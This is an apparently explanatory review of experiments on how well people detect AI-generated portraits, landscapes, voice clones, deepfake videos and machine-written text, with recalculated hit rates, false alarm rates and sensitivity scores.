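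The complexity of the scene, the type of fault and the viewing time all affected how accurately people judged an image. The website set the time limits at random, so differences in accuracy between, say, one second and twenty cannot be due to careful people choosing to look longer. Kamali and colleagues give the example of images that spread on social media in March 2023 and appeared to show Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest. These looked realistic at first glance but had distorted hands and faces, and misplaced shadows. Someone scrolling past would easily miss faults that a participant with twenty seconds and a question to answer has a reason to search for.

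The fourth influence was curation. Kamali and colleagues conclude from its effect that the diffusion models of 2024 could not produce large numbers of images indistinguishable from photographs without a person to select the good ones. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, where he calls many generated images "so obviously fake".

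Scores can be low when the experimenter picks only convincing images. In one web experiment, 165 people completed 233 rounds of twenty pictures drawn from a set of 120 carefully selected hard cases. The real pictures came from a large public collection and the generated ones from Midjourney. Average accuracy was 54%, and people improved little with repeated attempts. They took 7.3 seconds over each picture on average, more than twice as long as Kim and Kim's participants took over a portrait, but did far worse. People who can set their own pace often look longer at a picture because it is hard to judge.

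Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% on a test that used art instead of photographs. The test used prestigious human works and left out AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands. According to the post, this made the contest fairer but less realistic, since many AI images do have such errors. The choice of human works also affected the results, because some real pictures are easier to recognize as real than others. An experimenter who looks for real pictures that seem artificial will raise the false alarm rate.

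False alarms have consequences outside the laboratory. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who publicly claimed that a real photograph of his opponent was AI-generated. If people became better at catching generated images only by doubting everything, they would be more likely to believe such claims.

### Landscapes, buildings and other subjects

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab tested a wider range of subjects with an online game, the Real or Not Quiz. Each round contained fifteen images chosen at random from stock photo libraries and image generators. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people around the world and found that 62% were correct.

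With that many judgements, people who were guessing would be very unlikely to score 62% if half the images were generated. But the effect is small. For an unbiased viewer, 62% on a balanced test corresponds to a d' of about 0.6, less than a third of the value for Kim and Kim's portraits. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) misstates the result in its headline, because 62% is the share of judgements that were correct, not the share of people who can recognise generated images.

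Roca and colleagues found that people did best on human portraits and had much more trouble with natural and urban landscapes. TechSpot's coverage of the study reported 65% accuracy on images of people. Most people have looked at faces all their lives and will notice a slightly wrong one, but few would notice an implausible arrangement of rocks. An extra finger is also easier to spot than an extra tree, because landscapes have no standard number of trees.

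In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, people did worse on faces than on landscapes, but the faces came from adversarial networks, which specialised in faces. The advantage of portraits in Microsoft's quiz thus seems to depend on how the portraits were made as well as on any human talent for reading faces. The quiz result is also consistent with Kamali and colleagues' work on complexity, because all their images contained people. A crowded group photograph and a forest are both more complicated than a portrait, but the forest has no hands to examine.

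The choice of real images probably matters too. Stock photographs are often carefully lit and retouched, and their models tend to have flawless skin, so they share some of the features that people take for signs of AI. Kim and Kim's photographs came from Flickr, which has many ordinary snapshots. If this guess is right, people would mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones more often in Microsoft's quiz than in the portrait test, even if both used the same generated images.

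Högemann and colleagues' *What you see is not what you get anymore* also used everyday categories such as landscapes, architecture and interiors rather than faces. According to the summary in *Can You Trust What You See?*, overall accuracy was moderate, but detection rates were substantially lower for images from more advanced models. Lago and colleagues had found the same for faces, so the decline is not limited to one subject or to adversarial networks.

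### From 71% to 54%

The research group Epoch AI gives the clearest figures for a decline in people's ability to spot AI-generated images. In Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

Das describes 54% as close to chance, but this figure is a hit rate, the share of generated images that people identify. The chance level for a hit rate is the rate at which the same people call photographs generated, not 50%. A group that identifies 54% of generated images is guessing only if it also labels 54% of photographs as generated. If it mislabels far fewer photographs, it can tell the two apart reasonably well.

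The table shows how much this matters at different false alarm rates. The lowest rate is from Kim and Kim's portrait test, and the middle one is from the survey by Cooke and colleagues. The accuracy figures assume that half the images are generated.

| False alarm rate | 71% of generated images identified | 54% of generated images identified |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | accuracy 78.5%, d' 1.63 | accuracy 70%, d' 1.18 |
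| 35% | accuracy 68%, d' 0.94 | accuracy 59.5%, d' 0.49 |
| 54% | accuracy 58.5%, d' 0.45 | accuracy 50%, d' 0 |

The same 54% could therefore reflect anything from guessing to 70% accuracy. The difference between the two columns depends much less on the false alarm rate. If people judged the old and new images among the same photographs, they had one false alarm rate for both, and d' fell by about 0.45 whatever that rate was. Das's figures are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that newer images are harder to detect than for the claim that people have reached chance.

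That conclusion would be weaker if different people had judged the two sets of images, or if the photographs had changed. A more trusting group would identify fewer generated images even if the images were no more realistic. The older images also came from early versions of one product and the newer ones from a mixture of recent products, so some of the fall may reflect differences between companies instead of progress over time.

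The 54% from the hard Midjourney cases is the share of all judgements that were correct, including those of real images, on pictures chosen for their difficulty, so it has a different meaning from the identical figure above. Kim and Kim's 85.2% is also a share of all judgements, but on a narrow set of portraits, so it and Das's figure can both be correct even though both concern generators from 2025.

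### Old generators that still deceive

Newer generators are harder to detect when researchers compare them on similar pictures, but a generator's release date alone is a poor guide to how hard its images are to detect. In Microsoft's quiz, the images that most often fooled people came from generative adversarial networks, the oldest technology in the test. TechSpot describes these images as deepfakes that showed only a face in profile or used inpainting, which fills in part of an existing picture.

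Profile portraits and inpainted photographs both give viewers few clues. A profile hides one eye and one ear, so viewers can't check whether the two sides of the face match. In an inpainted photograph, most of the image may be real, including the light, the background and the camera's grain. Such pictures do not always count as generated media, meaning media largely produced by an AI model, and a detection score for them partly measures how little the program changed. Generating a whole scene from a sentence, as modern generators do, is much harder.

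Differences between generators of the same age can also be large. Kim and Kim used ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in the same month and found a gap of 8.5 percentage points between them, half the 17-point fall that Das reports between early Midjourney and the models released since 2025. In Ramos's review, the hit rate for FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model, was 29%, far below Das's figure for newer generators. A trend line through a few generators can therefore change direction when one is added or dropped, which makes it a weak basis for predicting when people will fail altogether.

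The newest generator isn't always the best choice for deception. A fake profile needs only one believable face, which StyleGAN2 could already produce in 2020. StyleGAN2 could not generate a picture of a particular politician in a crowded room, and progress since 2022 has mattered most for such images.

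## Experiments with recorded speech and with video

Unlike a portrait, a recording shows how a person talks or moves, so an odd stress on a word or a hand that sinks into a table can expose a fake that was convincing for the first second. In January 2024, an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for $150. He used ElevenLabs, a company that clones voices for as little as $5 a month.

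A voter who answered the call could have become suspicious because the voice did not sound human or because it did not sound like Biden. Either can happen without the other, since a human impressionist sounds human however poor the imitation, and a clone can sound artificial but still be recognisable as the person it imitates.

### Whether a voice sounds human

In a 2023 experiment that compared single clips with pairs, Mai and colleagues asked listeners only whether speech was real or fake. The real clips came from one woman reading English and another reading Mandarin, and listeners probably knew neither of them. Accuracy was about the same in both languages. But with one speaker per language, any peculiarity of a single voice or its imitation affects half the results. The clips were also short, at 2 to 11 seconds, while the Biden call lasted 40 seconds.

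Barrington and colleagues used many more speakers, 220 Americans who had recorded themselves. They gave two recordings from each person to ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and had the clone speak the words of that person's other recordings. In their test of naturalness, 300 listeners judged clips that lasted about five seconds on average, half of them real. Listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones and mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI.

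*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests run in October 2024, with 50 British residents in each. Each test used the same 40 human recordings. The first group heard them mixed with 40 invented voices, generated with ElevenLabs to match the speakers' sex, accent and age. The second group heard them mixed with 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of one speaker's recordings. The third group heard all 120 voices.

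| Test | Generated voices | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | Imitations of two speakers | 73% | 32% | 1.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones of 220 speakers | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, separate tests | Invented voices | 59% | 19% | 1.11 |
| | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed test | Invented voices | 61% | 28% | 0.86 |
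| | Clones | 30% | 28% | 0.06 |

Each d' in the table is calculated from the two rates beside it. Lavan and colleagues report a d' of 2.93 for the invented voices in the mixed test, but this does not match the percentages they report. They also treat the human voice as the target, so their hit and false alarm rates are defined the opposite way from those in the table, and their criterion has the opposite sign.

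Lavan and colleagues' listeners could not tell voice clones from people, while Barrington and colleagues' listeners did somewhat better with clones from the same service. Differences between the studies' real recordings probably explain much of the gap. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both human and generated speech. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in and included people answering questions in their own words. Every listener correctly judged six of their clips, all of them real and five of them unscripted. These clips contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% on unscripted clips and 57% on scripted ones. Listeners may therefore succeed by recognizing signs of a human speaker in the real recordings, even if nothing in the clones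 sounds wrong.

The other voices in a test also affect how listeners judge a recording. Listeners called 19% of the human recordings AI when they heard them among invented voices, but 38% when they heard the same recordings among clones. With no obviously artificial voices for comparison, they seem to have become more suspicious of every voice. In the mixed test they identified only 30% of the clones, down from 42%, perhaps because they mostly suspected the invented voices. Their ability to tell clones from human voices had hardly changed, however.

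Unlike some generated faces, the clones did not seem more human than real voices, though Lavan and colleagues had predicted that they might. Before learning that any of the voices were artificial, listeners rated the invented voices as slightly more trustworthy than human ones, 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100. As with StyleGAN2 faces, people can respond favourably to a generated voice even when they can often tell, if asked directly, that it is not human.

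### Whether a voice sounds like the right person

Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When both clips came from one real person, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was an AI clone of the voice in the other, the median listener still said "same" in 83% of cases. The median listener said "same" in only 11% of cases when the clips came from two real people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" every time.

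Participants did notice some difference, since only 27% accepted every clone, while 59% accepted every genuine pair. But these results are worse for potential victims of fraud than the ones on naturalness, because an employee who takes a call from the boss is more likely to wonder whether it is really her than whether the voice is a machine's, and people usually accept a clone as the person it imitates.

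People judged longer clips more accurately when asked whether a voice was real, but when asked whether two clips came from the same person, they answered "same" more often for longer clips. The second analysis pooled genuine pairs with pairs that included a clone, so it cannot show whether the extra seconds helped listeners recognise real speakers or made clones more convincing. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, but their evidence for this comes only from the tests of whether a voice was real.

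People do better with voices they know well, at least against human imitators. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) played 206 people speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, some in the presidents' own voices and some re-recorded by voice actors. Listeners who heard only the sound judged about 85% of the actors' recordings and 24% of the real ones to be fake, which gives a d' of about 1.7. The actors were human, so listeners must have relied on knowing how the two presidents speak.

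Familiarity with a speaker may help less against a clone of their voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve earlier experiments on speech. Five of them found accuracy between 60% and 80%, including a listening game that its organisers later repeated with newer generators. In another, people who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of his voice only 37% of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so that result is not comparable with 37% in a test with two answers.

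### Listening while doing something else

In most experiments, people only listen for fakes. Gohsen and colleagues wanted to know whether people do worse when they are distracted, as they might be while scrolling through social media. They cloned the voices of four newsreaders from NBC and the BBC with TorToise, a free program, using at least an hour of each person's broadcasts. The clones spoke the same sentences as real broadcasts, so listeners could not identify them by their wording. Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 first heard each newsreader's real voice, then judged clips of 11 to 15 seconds in a laboratory.

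During half of the clips, the volunteers also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with this extra task and 68% without it. Across both conditions, volunteers caught 63% of the clones and called 30% of the real clips fake.

The small difference does not prove that distraction is harmless. With only 30 people, the scores are compatible with anything from a true loss of about seven points to a gain of about three. The extra task was also light, and six volunteers found listening easier with the digits than without.

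In a further test, the volunteers heard the newsreaders over ordinary news footage that showed no speaker. Accuracy rose to 75%, although the footage contained no clue to whether the voice was real. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that having a second thing to attend to can improve concentration. Volunteers may also have improved with practice, because this test always came last. Average accuracy was 65% in whichever listening task a volunteer did first and 68% in the next. That rise was not statistically significant, and the footage test had only eight clips per person, so neither explanation is firmly established.

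TorToise was already several years old at the time, and the ElevenLabs clones in the other experiments date from 2024, so newer speech generators have since replaced all the ones tested.

### Face swaps and altered speeches

Early video experiments used face swaps and had conflicting results on whether viewers could detect them better than chance. *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) reported that they could not. In a larger experiment by Groh, Epstein and colleagues, published in a journal in 2022, the 15,016 participants did about as well as the leading detection program.

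Both groups took their videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection that technology companies built to test detection software. Groh and colleagues point out that Köbis's team used 11 of the 166 videos in the larger experiment. Some videos in the collection are blurry, dark or grainy, which hides mistakes, and a set of 11 can easily include too many of these videos. Showing the same 11 videos to more people would make the average for them more precise, but would not make them more typical of face swaps.

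In the 2024 experiments on political speeches, participants received each speech at random as a transcript, a silent video, a sound recording or a full video. Half of the 32 Biden and Trump speeches were real. For each of the others, the researchers wrote a speech, recorded it in an imitation of the president's voice, and used a generator to match his lip movements to the recording. Voice actors did the imitations in the first experiment, which had 501 recruited participants, and a speech generator produced them in a later one, which had 1,006.

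| Version of the speech | Accuracy with actors' voices | Accuracy with generated voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Participants did only slightly better than chance from the words alone, so what a politician would plausibly say was a weak guide. Sound helped more than silent video, and the two together helped most. Besides the voices, the columns also differ in what participants knew. In the first experiment, they knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. In the later experiment, they had neither advantage.

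In a further experiment, Groh and colleagues compared the two kinds of fake voice more fairly by showing the same 302 people full videos with both. The participants detected 83% of the videos with actors' voices and 72% of those with generated voices, and called 14% of the real speeches fake, which gives a d' of about 2.0 for the actors and 1.7 for the generated voices. So in 2023, a generated imitation of a president was already harder to detect than an actor's.

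Participants in the later experiment saw either 4 or 16 fakes among 20 speeches, without being told how many to expect. Those who saw 16 were about seven points more accurate on real speeches and six points less accurate on fakes than those who saw 4. They seem to have assumed that real and fake speeches were roughly equal in number and spread their answers accordingly. If they had adapted to the high number of fakes, they would have said "fake" more readily.

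Both presidents have given thousands of well-lit speeches to a fixed camera. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested less polished footage. Volunteers filmed themselves at home with their phones while they drank coffee, opened closets and moved around, and the researchers then swapped the faces with free software. One group of 100 people judged these videos, and another group of 100 judged face swaps based on YouTube videos, in which people mostly faced the camera. Each person saw 60 videos out of 1,000, half of them fake.

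People correctly judged 78.4% of the home videos and 74.3% of the YouTube ones, while the 95 detection programs averaged 53.7% and 61.0%. When Postiglione and colleagues combined the programs' verdicts, accuracy reached 86.9% on the YouTube videos, well above that of a typical person, but only 60.7% on the home videos. The programs had learned from much cleaner footage and often flagged genuine home recordings as fake, while people were more likely to miss well-made swaps.

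Shaky footage can cause errors in a face swap, but it can also hide them. In early 2025 a US judge asked the same laboratory for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. The camera moved and zoomed, and his raised arms sometimes hid part of his face. Both people and software found the video hard to identify as fake.

### Clips generated from start to finish

Text-to-video generators make the whole scene, so a viewer can look for mistakes anywhere in the frame. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people who each judged 20 clips were right 75.3% of the time. The fakes included entire generated scenes and real footage with small alterations, which people found hard to spot. People also had more trouble with clips from Google's Veo 2, which had more coherent motion than clips from older generators.

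Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in 2025, and several groups have tested them and their successors. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds. Five designers had made several versions of each generated clip and kept the best. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 with silent clips of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They screened the clips for realism and tried them out on 100 other people before choosing the final set.

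Runway, which sells a video generator, published *The Turing Reel* in January 2026 to show how realistic its new model, Gen-4.5, was. The study's 1,043 participants judged ten real and ten generated clips of five seconds each. Every generated clip started from the first frame of a real one, and Runway made each clip once, without picking the best of several attempts. The description of the method makes clear that participants judged clips one at a time, although the introduction says they saw two videos made from the same frame, which sounds like a paired test.

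*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on videos of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips from seven generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged whether each of 17,850 videos of crises was real or generated, and could also answer "uncertain".

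| | Clips | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.64 |
| Runway | People, animals, nature and cities | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crises | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |

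People did better than chance in all five tests, but they missed about four or five of every ten generated clips. Shykula and colleagues' viewers had the lowest hit rate in the table, 52.6%, but the second-highest d', because they called only 24% of real clips fake. The paper, subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, describes that hit rate as near chance, but as with Epoch AI's 54% for images, it should be compared with the false alarm rate rather than with 50%.

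Their experiment gives better evidence that newer videos are harder to detect. The same viewers also judged clips from two older collections, made mostly with face swaps and programs that animate a face to match speech. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in the other. They mistook real clips for fakes at similar rates in all three sets, so the lower hit rate on the new clips means they were less able to tell fake from real. Their sensitivity (d') was about 1.35 and 1.13 for the older collections and 0.77 for the new clips.

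Runway reports that more than 90% of people could not reliably tell its clips from real video. It counted people as reliable if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right, which 9.5% did. But 20 clips are too few to identify who can reliably tell the difference. Someone with a true accuracy of 70% would get 15 or more right only about 42% of the time. If everyone had a true accuracy of 57.1%, the average in the test, about 8% would pass by luck. If everyone were guessing, only 2% would. The results are more consistent with nearly everyone having a slight ability to tell the difference than with a tenth of people having the ability and the rest having none. Runway had a commercial reason to want low scores, although its decision not to select the best clips made low scores harder to get.

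#### Large differences between generators

The averages also combine generators of very different quality. Shykula and colleagues showed all the clips among the same real videos, so the clips' hit rates are directly comparable.

| Generator | Starting point | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% |
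| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real first frame | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | Real first frame | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | Real first frame | 25.2% |

Each figure is based on roughly a hundred judgements and could be off by eight or ten points, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures is far larger. Viewers called the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame fake about as often as they called real footage fake, so they could not tell the two apart. LTX 2.3 is free to download, and the version tested took about three minutes to make a clip on one specialised processor.

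A ranking by preference is a poor substitute for a detection test. Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven in a public ranking based on which of two clips people prefer, yet its clips were the easiest to recognise as AI-generated. People may prefer striking, polished clips, but polish can make a supposed webcam recording look wrong.

Starting from a real first frame made fake clips much harder to detect for two of the three models that could generate video with or without one. The person, the room and the light come from a real recording, and in five seconds the generator has little time to depart from them. Runway's clips also began with real frames, which may help explain why its d' was the lowest of the five.

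Sarfraz and colleagues found the opposite. Their viewers caught 79% of the clips that an earlier LTX model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Viewers also judged 36% of real clips to be AI-generated, so d' for Veo 3 was only about 0.2. Each technique was tested with a different generator and only six clips, so the results cannot show whether the technique or the generator made the difference. Detection fell from 79% to 25% between the two LTX versions, which may reflect improvement in the model, but the newer clips were also shorter and showed only people talking.

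Subject matter affected how well viewers judged real clips as well as generated ones. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tended to assume a synthetic origin, but viewers answered "AI" only about 47% of the time across all subjects, so that suspicion applied to nature clips rather than to video in general. In Runway's test, accuracy was 58% to 65% on clips of people and 45% to 47% on clips of animals and architecture. Among the still images in Microsoft's quiz, portraits were also easier to judge than landscapes.

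#### Differences between viewers

Xue and colleagues divided their participants into quarters by score. The bottom quarter was right 45% of the time and the top quarter 82%. As in the portrait test, much of that gap is luck, so it overstates how much people differ in skill. Each participant judged only 18 clips, and with so few, luck accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in scores.

Before the test, people who went on to score in the bottom quarter expected to get 59% right, and those who went on to score in the top quarter expected 64%, so expectations were only weakly related to scores. Some low scorers were overconfident, but others had judged their ability reasonably and got an unlucky set of clips. On average, participants predicted 61.9% and scored 62.5%. They were less realistic when comparing themselves with other viewers, ranking themselves about 13 percentile points too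 high.

### Cues in speech

Listeners who explain their choices mention four broad kinds of evidence, which Gohsen and colleagues collected from earlier studies:

- the rise and fall of the voice, including emotion and monotony
- pronunciation, including accents, stumbles and filler words
- rhythm, including pace, pauses and breathing
- artefacts of recording or synthesis, such as echo, hiss and a metallic tone

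Prosody is the pattern of pitch, stress and timing in speech. A generator can pronounce every word correctly and still get the prosody wrong, because the right stress depends on what the speaker means. In "I didn't say she stole it", for example, stressing "she" implies that someone else did. Listeners have few chances to notice such a mistake in a single short sentence, which is one reason longer clips are easier to judge.

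Not every cue people mention is useful. Barrington and colleagues compared the best and worst fifths of their listeners. Both groups often relied on inflection, but the worst relied just as much on breathing, while the best more often mentioned the pace of speech. Modern generators can add breaths, so breathing is no longer evidence that a voice is real. Background noise was another popular cue, but its average level had no measurable effect on performance. Listeners can also interpret the same feature in opposite ways. One of Gohsen's volunteers took a relaxed delivery as a sign of a real voice, and another took an irritated one as a sign of a fake.

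### Cues in motion, and in sound matched to picture

A generated video can have visible faults even when every frame looks like a photograph. A ring may vanish between two frames, a cup may change shape behind a hand, or a walking person may slide over the ground. *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* describes a collection of about 4,300 such faults that people marked in 3,300 generated videos, an average of only about 1.3 per video. For each fault, they marked where it appeared in the picture and when it began and ended. If a clip has one brief fault, cutting the clip from ten seconds to five may remove the only evidence that it was generated.

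In a video of someone speaking, viewers can also check whether the lips match the sound. People have to close their lips for a moment to say "p", "b" or "m", so if the mouth stays open during a "b", the picture and the sound cannot both be original. The sound should also fit the scene. For example, a glass should ring when it touches the table, and a voice in a bathroom should echo.

People do not always take a mismatch between sound and picture as a sign that a video has been altered. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers liked a video less when its sound and picture were out of sync, but were not much more likely to say that someone had altered it. Some suspected alteration even in the untouched version. Badly synchronised video calls are common, so viewers have an innocent explanation for the mismatch. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a study with 960 judgements of 96 videos, people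 rarely judged real videos to be fake but missed many fakes. When they did notice a fake, they had difficulty telling whether the sound, the picture or both had been changed.

A believable picture can also make a false voice more convincing. When Groh and colleagues played the voice actors' recordings over real footage of the presidents, the share of actors that people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. People also accepted more of the real recordings, and d' stayed at about 1.7, so the footage made them more inclined to believe any voice they heard but no worse at telling real from fake.

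Whether sound or picture helps people more depends on what the recording shows. Sound helped more with political speeches, where the picture was mostly real and the fake voice had to resemble a famous one. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people compared ordinary users' videos with fully generated ones and were most accurate when they had visual cues. Veo 3 and Sora 2 generate sound along with the picture, but Sarfraz, Xue and Shykula all removed it from their clips. Their participants therefore couldn't judge whether the sound matched the lip movements or the rest of the picture, as viewers with the volume on could.

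### How compression removes these cues

Phones, video calls and social media compress recordings to save data. An audio compressor splits sound into frequency bands, stores the loud ones fairly precisely, and discards much of the sound that is very high or that a louder sound would drown out. This often removes faint clicks, hiss and the metallic edge of a synthetic voice. A traditional phone line removes even more, because it carries almost nothing above about 3,400 hertz. A listener on the phone therefore misses many of the artefacts but can still judge the caller's prosody and pace, because pitch and timing survive.

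Video compression works mainly by avoiding repetition. The program stores a complete picture every so often. For the frames in between, it records how blocks of that picture have moved and adds a rough correction. At low data rates the corrections become too coarse to preserve pores, single hairs or a slight flicker at the edge of a swapped face, and smooth patches take their place. This hides mistakes in generated video and gives real skin the waxy look that people associate with AI. Compression can therefore lead people to miss more fakes and to mistake more real videos for fakes.

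Video shows lip movements less accurately when a poor connection forces the program to drop frames. At 25 frames per second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so lips that close for 100 milliseconds appear closed in two or three frames. At 8 frames per second, each frame lasts 125 milliseconds, and the closure can fall between two frames. A real speaker then seems to say "b" with an open mouth, so viewers can no longer use this mismatch to identify a fake.

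Experimenters usually convert real and generated items to the same format so that differences in file quality don't give away the answer, as Barrington and colleagues did with their sound files and Shykula and colleagues with their videos. But this means people judge cleaner recordings than they would get from a phone call or a much-forwarded clip. Postiglione and colleagues cite earlier findings that compression and noise strongly affect both people and software. Their home videos came straight from phones, with poor light and unsteady framing, so people's 78% score on them applies to rough filming rather than to heavy compression.

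## Experiments with text and conversation

Compression can't hide flaws in generated text, because typed words reach the reader unchanged. But text also has fewer flaws to find. An image generator must imitate photographic grain and a speech generator must imitate breathing, whereas a language model uses the same letters a person does. Readers can judge text only by its word choice and meaning.

### News articles from larger and larger models

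Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and tested whether people could tell its news articles from human ones. They took 25 headlines with subtitles from the site newser.com and had models with different numbers of parameters (the values that change during training) write an article of about 200 words for each headline. A program selected the output, so nobody could pick out the most convincing articles. About 80 Americans per model then read human and generated articles and judged who or what had written each one, choosing from five answers that included "I don't know".

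Excluding "I don't know" answers, accuracy was 76% for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and 52% for the largest, with 175 billion. But accuracy rose from 61% for the second-smallest model to 68% for the next one up, perhaps because each model had its own group of readers. Readers scored 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention.

Only 12% of readers recognised that the most deceptive article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, was machine-written. If they had been guessing, about half would have been right, so something in the article must have persuaded most of them that a person wrote it. The average of 52% therefore doesn't mean that readers were guessing on every article.

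Larger models and fine-tuned models can both be harder to detect. In *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024), readers of Italian news scored 85% at detecting text from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 73% for one with 65 billion. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, the scores fell to 74% and 65%, so the small model was about as hard to detect as the large one had been without fine-tuning. Llama had learned mostly from English text, and before fine-tuning it sometimes switched between Italian and English, which is easy to spot.

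### The reasons readers give

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3 with its predecessor GPT-2 on stories, local news and recipes. Each of 780 paid online workers read five texts and rated them on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 tests, about two thirds of answers were "human", and readers identified only about 36% of the generated texts.

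Many of these readers expected machines to write badly. When they explained their answers, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as meaning, and one wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". They also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with one reader taking a spelling mistake as a sign of a person and another as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new readers one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 test. Written instructions raised accuracy to 52%, pairs of human and generated texts to 53%, and three practice texts with explained answers to 55%. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Readers who had the practice texts caught about 50% of the generated texts instead of 36%. Overall accuracy rose by only five points, so part of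 the gain in catching generated texts must have come from readers being more willing to answer "machine".

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether the cues readers use to identify AI-written text are reliable, using self-presentations like those in online profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that accuracy was between 50% and 52% across their six experiments, which had 4,600 participants in total. Readers were 5% more likely to attribute a text to AI if it had grammatical mistakes, although such texts were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They also took the first person and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither was significantly related to who had written the text.

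These shared mistakes are worse than random guessing because someone can exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues trained a program to predict which texts people would call human, then used it to choose AI-generated self-presentations. Readers rated these as more human than self-presentations written by people. As with StyleGAN2 faces, people can score near 50% while consistently relying on a mistaken idea of what a human product looks like.

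### Finding the point where the machine takes over

People who use a language model often write the beginning of a text and let the model continue. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) used a game to test whether players could tell where the model took over. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and had to stop at the first generated sentence. The first sentence was always human-written, and about a tenth of the passages were human-written throughout. The players were students in an artificial intelligence course, and most of the continuations came from versions of GPT-2.

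Players picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When a passage contained generated text, they stopped somewhere in the generated part 72.3% of the time, so they often noticed the change late.

Players could earn up to five points per round, and earned fewer the later they stopped. They averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 expected by chance. Dugan and colleagues also included passages that jumped from one news story to an unrelated one. Players averaged only 2.75 points on these, although a careful reader could hardly miss the jump, so some of the low scores reflect inattention. Students who received a detailed guide and extra course credit for high scores improved as they played. Students who received the same credit regardless of their scores did not improve. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward.

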